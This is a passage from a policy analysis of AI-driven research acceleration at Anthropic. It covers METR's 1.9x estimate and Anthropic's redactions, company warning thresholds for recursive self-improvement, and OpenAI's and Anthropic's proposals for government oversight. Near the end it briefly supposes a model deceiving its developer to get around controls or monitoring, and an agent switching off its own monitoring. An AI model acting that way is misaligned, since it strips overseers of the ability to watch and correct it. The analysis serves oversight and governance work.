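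Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lends this some support. In April it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Reasoning models could also explain part of the drop to 1.4, since pooling all developers would bring OpenAI's 2024 speedup into METR's baseline period.

METR partly agrees, since it also thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress is still fast a year later. OpenAI's progress stayed fast after 2024 without much help from agents, so continued fast progress isn't enough to show that AI is sustaining it. OpenAI should be the better test case. Its researchers now use agents heavily, so if agents doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should show a second acceleration. In the public data, nostalgebraist sees only one. Including OpenAI's unreleased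 models could change that result, as including Anthropic's did, but no outsider has published the same analysis of them.

According to METR, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, but employees described "signs of life" suggesting that it may soon be able to. If METR's 80% estimate is right, then the gain comes almost entirely from people working with AI.

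### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reports that Anthropic wanted to keep out confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. That reason is plausible, since competitors who learned which training method had produced the largest gains would know what to copy. But the most valuable commercial secrets are largely the same facts as the best evidence about self-improvement, so a company that protects its secrets will usually hide that evidence too.

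METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it.

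Readers can still check part of the case. Epoch AI's index is public, and nostalgebraist found Anthropic's late-2025 change of slope there without any internal data. Readers can redo METR's arithmetic, or ask how the conclusion would change if 1.4 were right. They can't check the scores of the unreleased models, the growth of training compute or the reasons for the 80%. So the public has reasonably good evidence that Anthropic sped up and weaker evidence of how much, but it has to take METR's word for most of the explanation.

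METR has earned some trust on this question because it published the 2025 trial in which AI made developers slower. Mowshowitz also reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Evaluators are more persuasive when they change their minds after seeing the data, but METR's critics would still be right to want to see it themselves.

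Anthropic also cancelled one part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion about how the company divides its compute between improving capabilities and safety work. The cancellation doesn't affect the 1.9 figure, but it shows how much control a company keeps when it invites its own assessor.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra starts from METR's conclusion about overall progress and infers how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be. Redwood Research worked in the other direction, calculating overall progress from uplift.

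Model capabilities improve through better software and more training compute. If software normally supplies between half and two-thirds of progress, and everything else carries on as before, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain. Finding better software takes labour and experimental compute. If these matter equally and experimental compute grows no faster than before, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Speeding up software progress 2 to 3 times therefore requires a labour uplift of about 4 to 9 times.

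Cotra raises this to about 10 because several months of faster research have used up some of the easier ideas. The figure is serial labour acceleration in Redwood's sense, as if every researcher worked ten times as fast.

The estimate depends heavily on how large the acceleration is. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to METR's different results, attributing 80% of each acceleration to AI and leaving out the adjustment for easy ideas.

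| METR's result | Overall acceleration | Due to AI alone | Researcher uplift required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the alternative analyses | 1.1 | 1.1 | about 1.3 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 to 2.7 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 | 4.3 to 6.0 |
| Upper end of the main interval | 2.8 | 2.4 | 10 to 15 |

Anthropic's code figures and surveys from the first half of 2026 seemed compatible with an uplift between 1.5 and 3. An acceleration of 1.4 is easily consistent with that evidence, but 1.9 would require more uplift. Either uplift grew a lot over the summer as new internal models arrived, AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or the index overstates the speedup.

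Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift is consistent with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate that internal models give them around a twelvefold uplift. This is weak confirmation, because people in METR's survey reported much larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. If the same ratio applied to Anthropic's staff, a twelvefold gain in speed would mean a 5.6- to 8-fold gain in value.

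Cotra finds that if better AI speeds up researchers further, and the faster research produces better AI sooner, naively extrapolating the trend leads to superintelligence within a year. The forecast assumes that the acceleration compounds (an $r$ above 1 in the earlier equation).

A simple calculation, which is not Cotra's model, shows how much depends on whether the pace keeps rising, and how quickly. Suppose Anthropic's pace is now double the old one and rises smoothly, doubling with each further year's worth of progress at the old pace. The next year's worth would take a little over four months and the one after it just over two, and the pace would become infinite in less than nine months. If the pace instead doubled with every four years' worth of progress, it would take nearly three years to become infinite. If the pace stayed where it is, Anthropic would keep making two years' worth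 of progress per year.

METR's data contain only one change of slope, which is too little to choose between these cases. A second acceleration after October 2025 would be evidence of compounding, but the period is short and includes few models, and nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's line since the break as roughly straight. This doesn't refute Cotra, whose argument about easy ideas implies that even a straight line requires growing uplift, but nobody has yet observed the compounding that the forecast extrapolates.

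In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham (2026) tried to break the feedback into separate effects that researchers could measure. They are least certain about how much an increase in model capabilities speeds up algorithmic progress. They write that an acceleration could fizzle out if research ran short of data, training compute or experiments, or if models became much better at AI research without improving as much at other things. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. This is consistent with METR's work at Anthropic, which found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

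### Have public discoveries sped up?

If AI is making research much faster, some of the effect should be visible outside the companies. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for this effect in public records. They used AI agents to gather the data and looked for changes in slope around January 2026, whether or not anyone had credited AI with a particular discovery.

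The clearest change was in computer security. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Firefox's disclosures rose from 210 to 342 over the same periods. The number of more severe vulnerabilities generally grew less, as did the number that attackers are known to have exploited. One database of exploited vulnerabilities grew 10% in the first half of 2026, while total disclosures grew 45%. The number of discoveries can therefore rise much faster than their importance. In mathematics, METR saw a probable acceleration that was hard to measure, partly because a doubling of papers in some fields is weak evidence of their value.

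Optimisation is closest to what an AI developer does, and METR found no clear acceleration there. It followed seven long-running efforts to make a program or method more efficient. One is the nanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed score as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. The training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, but only five contributions came from AI, and they account for a fairly small share of the gain. The chess program Stockfish has improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change in pace. In a contest to train an image classifier quickly on CIFAR-10, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, which is not exceptional compared with earlier improvements.

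METR calls this somewhat of a puzzle, given how many companies have announced optimisations made by AI. The optimisation records are weak evidence against the Anthropic estimate. Some of the seven series have very few data points, and progress on old, heavily studied problems may be hard for anyone to speed up. Steady progress on nanoGPT since September 2025 may include AI work that nobody labelled. The contests also fix the goal, so they would not measure gains from better training data or new reinforcement learning tasks, which may account for much of a frontier developer's progress.

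Companies may also be keeping their best discoveries secret. Their internal models are stronger than the public ones, and Anthropic has limited how much Claude Fable 5 helps outsiders develop frontier models. If secrecy is the explanation, a developer could show this without revealing its methods by having its best internal model work on the nanoGPT speedrun and publishing only the time.

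## Company warning thresholds for AI-driven acceleration

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before. This matters beyond forecasting because one of several warning thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is based on a factor of two. The policy is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. Such a threshold works as a warning only if the company can tell when its models cross it and then does something it wouldn't have done otherwise.

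### What "double the rate of progress" means

Anthropic's models would cross the threshold for automated research if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They would also cross it if AI progress accelerated dramatically, probably because AI was automating the research. To meet this second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in overall capabilities. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

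Anthropic compares the new rate with the rate it would expect and with the fastest rate it has seen sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. If compute still tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' worth of improvement at the old pace. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not be enough.

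The July version also settled how to treat a case where progress stays at its old pace only because AI's help makes up for good ideas running out, and would be half as fast without AI. AI is then doubling the rate of progress in one sense, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the trend might continue. The company wants to detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and admits that this has been difficult to turn into a test. In effect, the rule uses faster progress with a plausible AI cause as a proxy for compounding, which nobody can yet measure.

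### What Anthropic would have to do

In most circumstances, crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

The strongest obligation is outside review. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. If a report covers a model beyond the threshold, and the redactions would keep an outsider from judging its conclusions, Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer a nearly unredacted copy of the full report. It asks the reviewer to publish an assessment within 30 days. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They must keep its trade secrets confidential but are otherwise free to criticise the report, the redactions and the company's conduct.

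Anthropic must delay development or deployment in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match their safeguards before going ahead. Neither requirement applies in a close race where some rivals have weak safeguards, and Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case.

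The policy also lists work that Anthropic plans to do at this level regardless of what its competitors do. It intends to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of alignment. Anthropic isn't waiting to reach the threshold before starting this work, and reported in April that it had already launched the security projects. It treats the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments.

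The most demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry. They include security that could withstand the best-resourced attackers and controls that even the chief executive couldn't bypass. Anthropic declines to promise that it will follow them unilaterally.

### From "very low" risk to "may imminently meet"

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and argued that the risk of these models causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. METR reviewed that part of the report with access to some non-public material and found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Besides the weak staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it,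 which is what the acceleration half of the threshold is meant to cover.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 came out, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR then updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make. Outside review worked fairly well here, since it found mistakes and prompted corrections, but this was an easy case because nobody thought Opus 4.6 was close to the threshold.

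In its August report, which covered models in use on 15 July, Anthropic concluded that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, so the threshold had not been met. It rated the risk from automated research as low. According to Webull, Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Anthropic expressed even less confidence in the private version of the report.

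In its review, published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These findings are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. The delay is more troubling, because the review appeared sixteen weeks after the date the August report covered. If METR's estimate of the current pace is right, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it would have made in about seven months at its old pace.

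That same week, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who quotes the filing, concludes from METR's assessment and the wording of the policy that Anthropic has already crossed it. The word "may" matters because the policy only requires Anthropic to *expect* a doubling. If Anthropic had written that it would soon reach double the old rate, it would have come close to declaring the threshold crossed.

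Investors can sue a company for leaving a serious risk out of such a filing, so companies tend to list everything that might go wrong. A warning in an S-1 is therefore weaker evidence than the same sentence in a technical report. But the filing also describes Anthropic's goals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the company's business plan, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. If that interpretation is right, Anthropic has told investors that it may soon cross its own warning threshold and that its business depends on going well past it.

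Anthropic has not disputed METR's overall assessment. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

### Has progress doubled?

The published estimates are so close to two that rounding can decide whether they meet the threshold. METR derived 1.97 from one indicator in the private August report and later put the acceleration at 1.9. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described this as "around twice as quickly". That is a fair summary for a news story, but a threshold of 2.0 treats 1.9 and 2.0 differently, even though both are well within METR's margin of error. Anthropic has not specified how confident it must be that progress has doubled, and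 it applies the lenient standard of "plausible" only to the cause.

The choice of reference period matters more. METR compares recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy's baseline is the *fastest* sustained rate without much AI help, which could be higher than the average for that period. If Anthropic had a sustained stretch 10% faster than the average, an acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.7. The definition also refers to AI progress in general and doesn't specify whether the baseline should come from Anthropic's models or all developers' models. With all developers' models included, METR's estimate is 1.4, well below the threshold.

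Then there is the other comparison, with the rate Anthropic would "expect". If this means the rate at which Anthropic would be progressing today without AI's help, the threshold is much further away. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. Without AI, then, progress would be about 1.18 times the old pace, and the actual pace is only 1.6 times that:

$$\frac{1.9}{1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 1.6.$$

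If AI's share of the speedup stayed at 80%, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the historical pace to be double what it would be without AI. Cotra compares today's pace only with the historical pace and finds that the threshold has been crossed. Both are reasonable readings of the threshold's wording.

Finally, the 1.9 depends on how people chose to construct the index. If a point at the top of the scale represented just over 5% more real progress than a point lower down, the 1.9 would become 2.0. METR's alternative estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 because they assume different distributions of task difficulty. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. More data of the same kind may not settle the matter quickly, although the estimates have been rising as newer models are added. Mowshowitz points out that about six weeks before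 METR's assessment, Anthropic estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

An evaluator could therefore reasonably conclude either that the threshold had been crossed or that it hadn't. A better rule would name the index, the models and the reference period in advance, and would treat the threshold as crossed unless Anthropic could show otherwise at a stated level of confidence. This would produce more false alarms, but each would be a small burden because crossing the threshold currently requires little more from Anthropic than an outside review.

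### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

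A company that doubled its pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but remain far below OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a fivefold acceleration. OpenAI's High level is closer to Anthropic's threshold, but it depends on researcher uplift, which surveys and trials have struggled to measure.

In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model it called instrumental in creating itself, OpenAI rated the model below High for self-improvement. That rating predates GPT-6 and OpenAI's announcement of an automated research intern, so it is a poor guide to where the company stands now. An intern is junior to a mid-career engineer, but each researcher can run several at once. The definition of High gives no way to weigh ten unreliable interns against one reliable engineer.

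The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, also has two levels for machine-learning research. The first is for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. The second is for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached.

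"Substantially" is vaguer than "double", so outsiders would find it harder to prove that Google had crossed its line, though Google also couldn't defend itself by citing a figure just under two, such as 1.97. Publishing a finding with a new model is another weakness, because acceleration happens to a company over months, and nobody knows on release day how much the model will speed up the work on its successor.

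| Level | Trigger | Measure | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research (July 2026) | AI could replace all research staff, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Cost of replacing staff; overall capabilities against expected and past rates | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Outside review of heavily redacted reports; delay in two competitive situations |
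| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | AI is worth a strong mid-career engineer to every researcher | Researchers' work in 2024 | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time | Time per generation in 2024 | As for High | Halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
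| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | AI substantially speeds up AI progress | Historical rates of progress | Internal governance bodies | Stronger security and a safety review, including for large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation (September 2025) | AI could do the work of any team improving AI | Comparable total cost | As for acceleration | Same review, with stricter security |

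OpenAI's Critical level has the toughest consequence in the table but also the most distant trigger. Once a company is producing a new generation of models every few weeks, it would have very little time to work out which safeguards are adequate.

### Can a company bind itself?

The argument for thresholds is that they commit a company before it knows how inconvenient the commitment will be, and leave a record that others can use to challenge it. The record has proved useful. Because Anthropic specified a factor of two, METR could dispute the company's conclusion and Cotra could argue that it had already crossed the threshold. Neither could have been so specific if Anthropic had promised only to watch for "significant" acceleration.

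The previous version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required certain safeguards for certain capabilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a commitment to pause development if those safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3.0, which has no such unilateral commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that it made no sense to make one "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

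Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the forum LessWrong defending the rewrite, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

That reply is accurate, but it is a large concession. Competition was always the most likely reason to break a promise to pause, so a promise with an exception for competition was never going to constrain the company much. Anthropic's worry about pausing alone is still reasonable, and it supports a conditional commitment in which each company slows down if the others do. The two situations that now require a delay are an attempt at such a commitment. But whether they apply depends on what rivals are building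 and how well they protect it, and Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell.

The other two companies have kept similar flexibility. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly discloses the adjustment. Google says its framework will be effective for society only if other developers adopt similar protections.

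Companies can also keep a threshold but change its definition. Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and revised it in February, April and July 2026. The July revision narrowed the definition and took effect a week before the date that the August Risk Report covered. Anthropic published its reasoning, which was sound, but a company whose figures are approaching a threshold is badly placed to decide where that threshold should be.

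Mowshowitz predicts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a developer whose model technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will modify the rule or find some way to ignore it. He thinks companies should honour thresholds even then. He also expects developers to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it technically falls short of a threshold. If both predictions are right, companies' responses depend mostly on their own judgement, and written thresholds are mainly useful for helping outsiders decide when to start asking questions.

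At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make that judgement. After approving a Risk Report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already impose. Since April, the trust has also been able to demand an external review. However, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

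Employees may be a stronger check in practice. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report, so they can compare it with what the public reads. Employees can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But they tend to own shares in a company whose value depends on fast progress, and none of them can order it to stop.

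Laws such as California's SB 53 require large developers to publish frameworks like these, but the companies still choose the thresholds. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

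## What OpenAI and Anthropic say governments lack

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for governments to take over some of the judgements that AI companies now make. The companies largely agree on what governments lack, but disagree about whether an official who finds a dangerous model should be able to stop its release. Neither specifies what the official could do about a dangerous model that its developer never releases.

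### What policymakers can't see

In its June blueprint, OpenAI writes that policymakers have little view of how far RSI has progressed or whether safeguards are keeping up, and don't know which indicators should prompt them to act. They also have no reliable way to measure progress towards RSI. This last gap is the hardest to close, because access to a company's data isn't enough. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, and its estimates of the company's acceleration still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

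OpenAI points to two other problems. Tests triggered by a company's plans to release a model can miss what the company does with the model before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Without shared measures, companies and countries also can't tell how far ahead their rivals are. That uncertainty may push them to move faster and make it harder to judge when extra safeguards are needed.

Most of OpenAI's remedies rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent and fund it. CAISI's director would report to the Secretary of Commerce or another senior cabinet-level official, and the center would get faster hiring and access to classified computers.

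| What policymakers lack | OpenAI's remedy | What someone still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| A way to measure progress towards RSI | CAISI develops methods with companies, academics and other agencies; companies share "appropriate" measurements | The methods, and a rule for what is appropriate |
| A view of models in internal use | Outside assessors, certified by CAISI, review developers periodically | The assessors, and how often they visit |
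| Knowledge of whether safeguards keep pace | CAISI evaluates the most capable models before public release; companies report incidents and pay for annual audits | Evaluation methods, and a definition of an incident |
| Indicators for when to act | CAISI analyses the findings and advises policymakers | The levels that should trigger action, and the action |
| Measures that companies and countries share | CAISI sets common standards and works with other countries' AI safety institutes | Agreement from the other countries |

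The periodic reviews matter most for RSI, because they would cover internal deployments and the company's own monitoring of its models. OpenAI doesn't say how often they should happen, and each review would have to cover more as AI progress speeds up.

### Advice with a deadline

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would evaluate a model and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The company would make that decision, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty.

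Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed each provision of the blueprint. Khan finds that its "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advice, and compares CAISI's role to a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure rule. Khan thinks publicity and the threat of liability work well enough together for most risks. They are much weaker against a catastrophe, since a lawsuit afterwards can't undo it.

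Because of the deadline, CAISI's check weakens as its workload grows, and AI-driven acceleration would increase that workload. Suppose CAISI can evaluate 20 models a year and five companies submit four each, so every model is evaluated. If AI doubles the companies' output, they submit 40 models a year and half reach the public unevaluated. Khan suggests funding CAISI to match the volume of submissions, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension alone would only postpone the problem, because with 40 submissions the backlog would grow by 20 models a year.

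The policy analyst Dean W. Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, defends the arrangement. Ball thinks mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency is the way to keep evaluation from turning into a licensing system. Mowshowitz adds that a formal veto may matter less than it seems, because the White House and the security agencies would act on a sufficiently alarming test result whether or not a statute required them to, and the major companies would cooperate.

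That is probably right when the danger is unmistakable. But much of the evidence on AI research automation is ambiguous, and informal pressure works poorly when one reasonable analysis gives 1.4 and another gives 1.9. Informal pressure also has no standard of proof and no right of appeal, so a government that relies on it alone could end up with an arbitrary version of the licensing system that Ball wants to avoid.

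### Testing models like aircraft

Eight days after OpenAI released its blueprint, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which would give governments the power that OpenAI withholds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for it in an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He explains that Anthropic had previously supported only transparency laws because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules would probably have missed them. He changed position after Claude Mythos Preview showed how good AI had become at finding security flaws. The essay compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes technical testing for them, with their release "blocked or reversed" if they fail.

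Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The rules cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the plan, treats automated research as a danger mainly because it could amplify the other three.

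The power to block would work in steps. A developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version, examine the models and publish a review. A government agency would then look for four kinds of violation:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required documents.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
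3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

For any of these, the agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use. Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court for each remedy and might be barred from acting on its own assessment of risk.

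Under the second of these limits, the agency could not act if the developer and the evaluator both rated the risk as low, even if its own staff disagreed, so the decision would in effect rest with the evaluator. For example, METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's warning threshold but posed a low risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic's paperwork had been in order, the agency would have had no violation to act on. Under this version of the plan, an acceleration in research would therefore not by itself trigger the power to block.

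The choice of evaluator would therefore matter a lot, and companies would be tempted to pick a lenient one. To address this, Anthropic proposes that government rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and, in high-stakes cases, assign highly rated ones at random. It presents the enforcement powers as a set of options and accepts that policymakers might start with a lighter version. This brings its position somewhat closer to OpenAI's than the aviation comparison suggests.

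### When the danger is inside the company

Suppose a company finishes model A in January and its researchers use it to build model B. In June the company releases B and keeps A to itself. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would evaluate B shortly before its release. By then A would have spent months writing code and running experiments, and any flaw it introduced could already be in B. Outside assessors would have seen A only if one of their visits fell in those months. Under Anthropic's plan, A would appear in a risk report if it was substantially riskier than the models the company sold, but the report might come out after A had finished its work.

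This is close to what already happens at Anthropic, which by August had an internal model that it did not plan to release.

A veto over releases wouldn't restrict how a company uses its models internally. It could even backfire, since a company that expects a veto has a reason to keep its best model in-house and use it to develop the next one. For internal use, the dispute over whether CAISI should advise or block matters only if the power to block extends beyond releases. Anthropic uses "deploy" for internal use in its section on risk reports, so a court might decide that a ban on deployment covers internal use too. But the list of remedies doesn't explicitly cover internal use, and none of the remedies would stop a training run. Lawmakers could close part of this gap by defining deployment to include using a model for AI research.

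The comparison with aviation supports a broader rule, under which a company would need permission before using a new AI model internally. In the United States, a manufacturer needs an experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration to test-fly a prototype, long before the aircraft carries passengers.

The two plans also treat internal incidents differently. OpenAI would require reports of critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", which might leave out a model that only employees use. Anthropic would require a report within 15 days if a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, but could cover a model used only in-house. Its plan counts loss of control as a separate type of incident only if it kills or injures someone,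 so an agent that openly switched off its own monitoring might not qualify.

Amodei expects that tougher measures may be needed, perhaps soon, when the most powerful systems resemble nuclear material that could be made into a weapon more than they resemble aircraft. The essay advises against legislating for that stage yet. Governments license the possession and processing of nuclear material even if the owner never sells any, and internal use of AI systems would call for the same kind of control. Amodei's later proposals for pacing AI development move in this direction.

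### Removing state law too early

OpenAI wants Congress to build on three state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The federal law would adopt their common requirements, add a role for CAISI, and then override, or "preempt", state laws on the same risks. OpenAI calls this sequence "reverse federalism".

Khan's most serious criticism is that Congress can override state law on the day it passes a bill, while evaluation methods, definitions and qualified assessors will take years to develop. Until then, companies could be free of the state rules without working federal ones to replace them. This would be a real loss because SB 53 is already in force and has penalties.

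The blueprint's wording supports this concern. OpenAI would make evaluations mandatory only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, but it sets no such condition for preemption, which would follow once the federal framework was "in place". That could mean either that Congress had passed the framework or that it was working.

Undefined terms could widen the gap, because the duty to evaluate models and the protection for whistleblowers both depend on what counts as a "severe risk", which OpenAI doesn't define. "Critical safety incident" may be just as hard to define. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

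Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and even then would limit it to the specific functions that Congress takes over. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation takes nearly the same position, in similar words, in *the path for federal frontier ai governance*. Anthropic's rule is better than OpenAI's, but a strong law would satisfy it even if the agency responsible for that law were understaffed. It would be safer to retire each state duty only once its federal replacement is working. For example, companies would keep reporting incidents to California until a federal office was receiving and investigating reports.

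Mowshowitz is open to a deal along OpenAI's lines, but worries that Congress would weaken state laws that are already compromises, preempt the rest, and never return to the subject. Fines of a million dollars would be too small to matter to companies this large, and Mowshowitz doubts that even a billion would be enough without the power to force compliance.

The shortage of assessors may be the easiest of these problems to solve. OpenAI wants CAISI to certify private assessors, which Khan says makes sense when there are too many assessments for the government to do itself. With about five frontier developers, the government could do the work directly, and assessors would not depend on fees from the companies they assess. Americans for Responsible Innovation would hand the work to approved private bodies gradually, once a healthy market for them exists, and the government would always keep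 the authority to step in.

METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the staff required. It took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or some 27 person-weeks. Repeating it at five companies every quarter would take about 550 person-weeks a year, or roughly a dozen full-time staff. Government assessors would need more people to cover security and safeguards too, but the cost would be small next to the $100 million a year that Khan says a draft House bill implies for CAISI. Hiring would be harder than funding, because people who can do this work can earn far more at the companies.

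### What governments could ask for now

Khan is right that no agreed measure of RSI exists, but governments could collect useful evidence without one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, proposes 14 metrics and rates how practical and how commercially sensitive each is.

Of the available metrics, compute efficiency comes closest to measuring the loop. It tracks how much less compute a company needs each year to reach the same score. If the company needs half as much as last year, efficiency has doubled. If the annual gain rose from twofold to threefold and then to fivefold, while research staff and experimental compute grew no faster than before, that would be much stronger evidence of compounding than any count of AI-written code. Measuring it would be expensive, because the company might have to train extra models just to make the comparison. Part of the gain could also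 come from methods that work better at larger scale.

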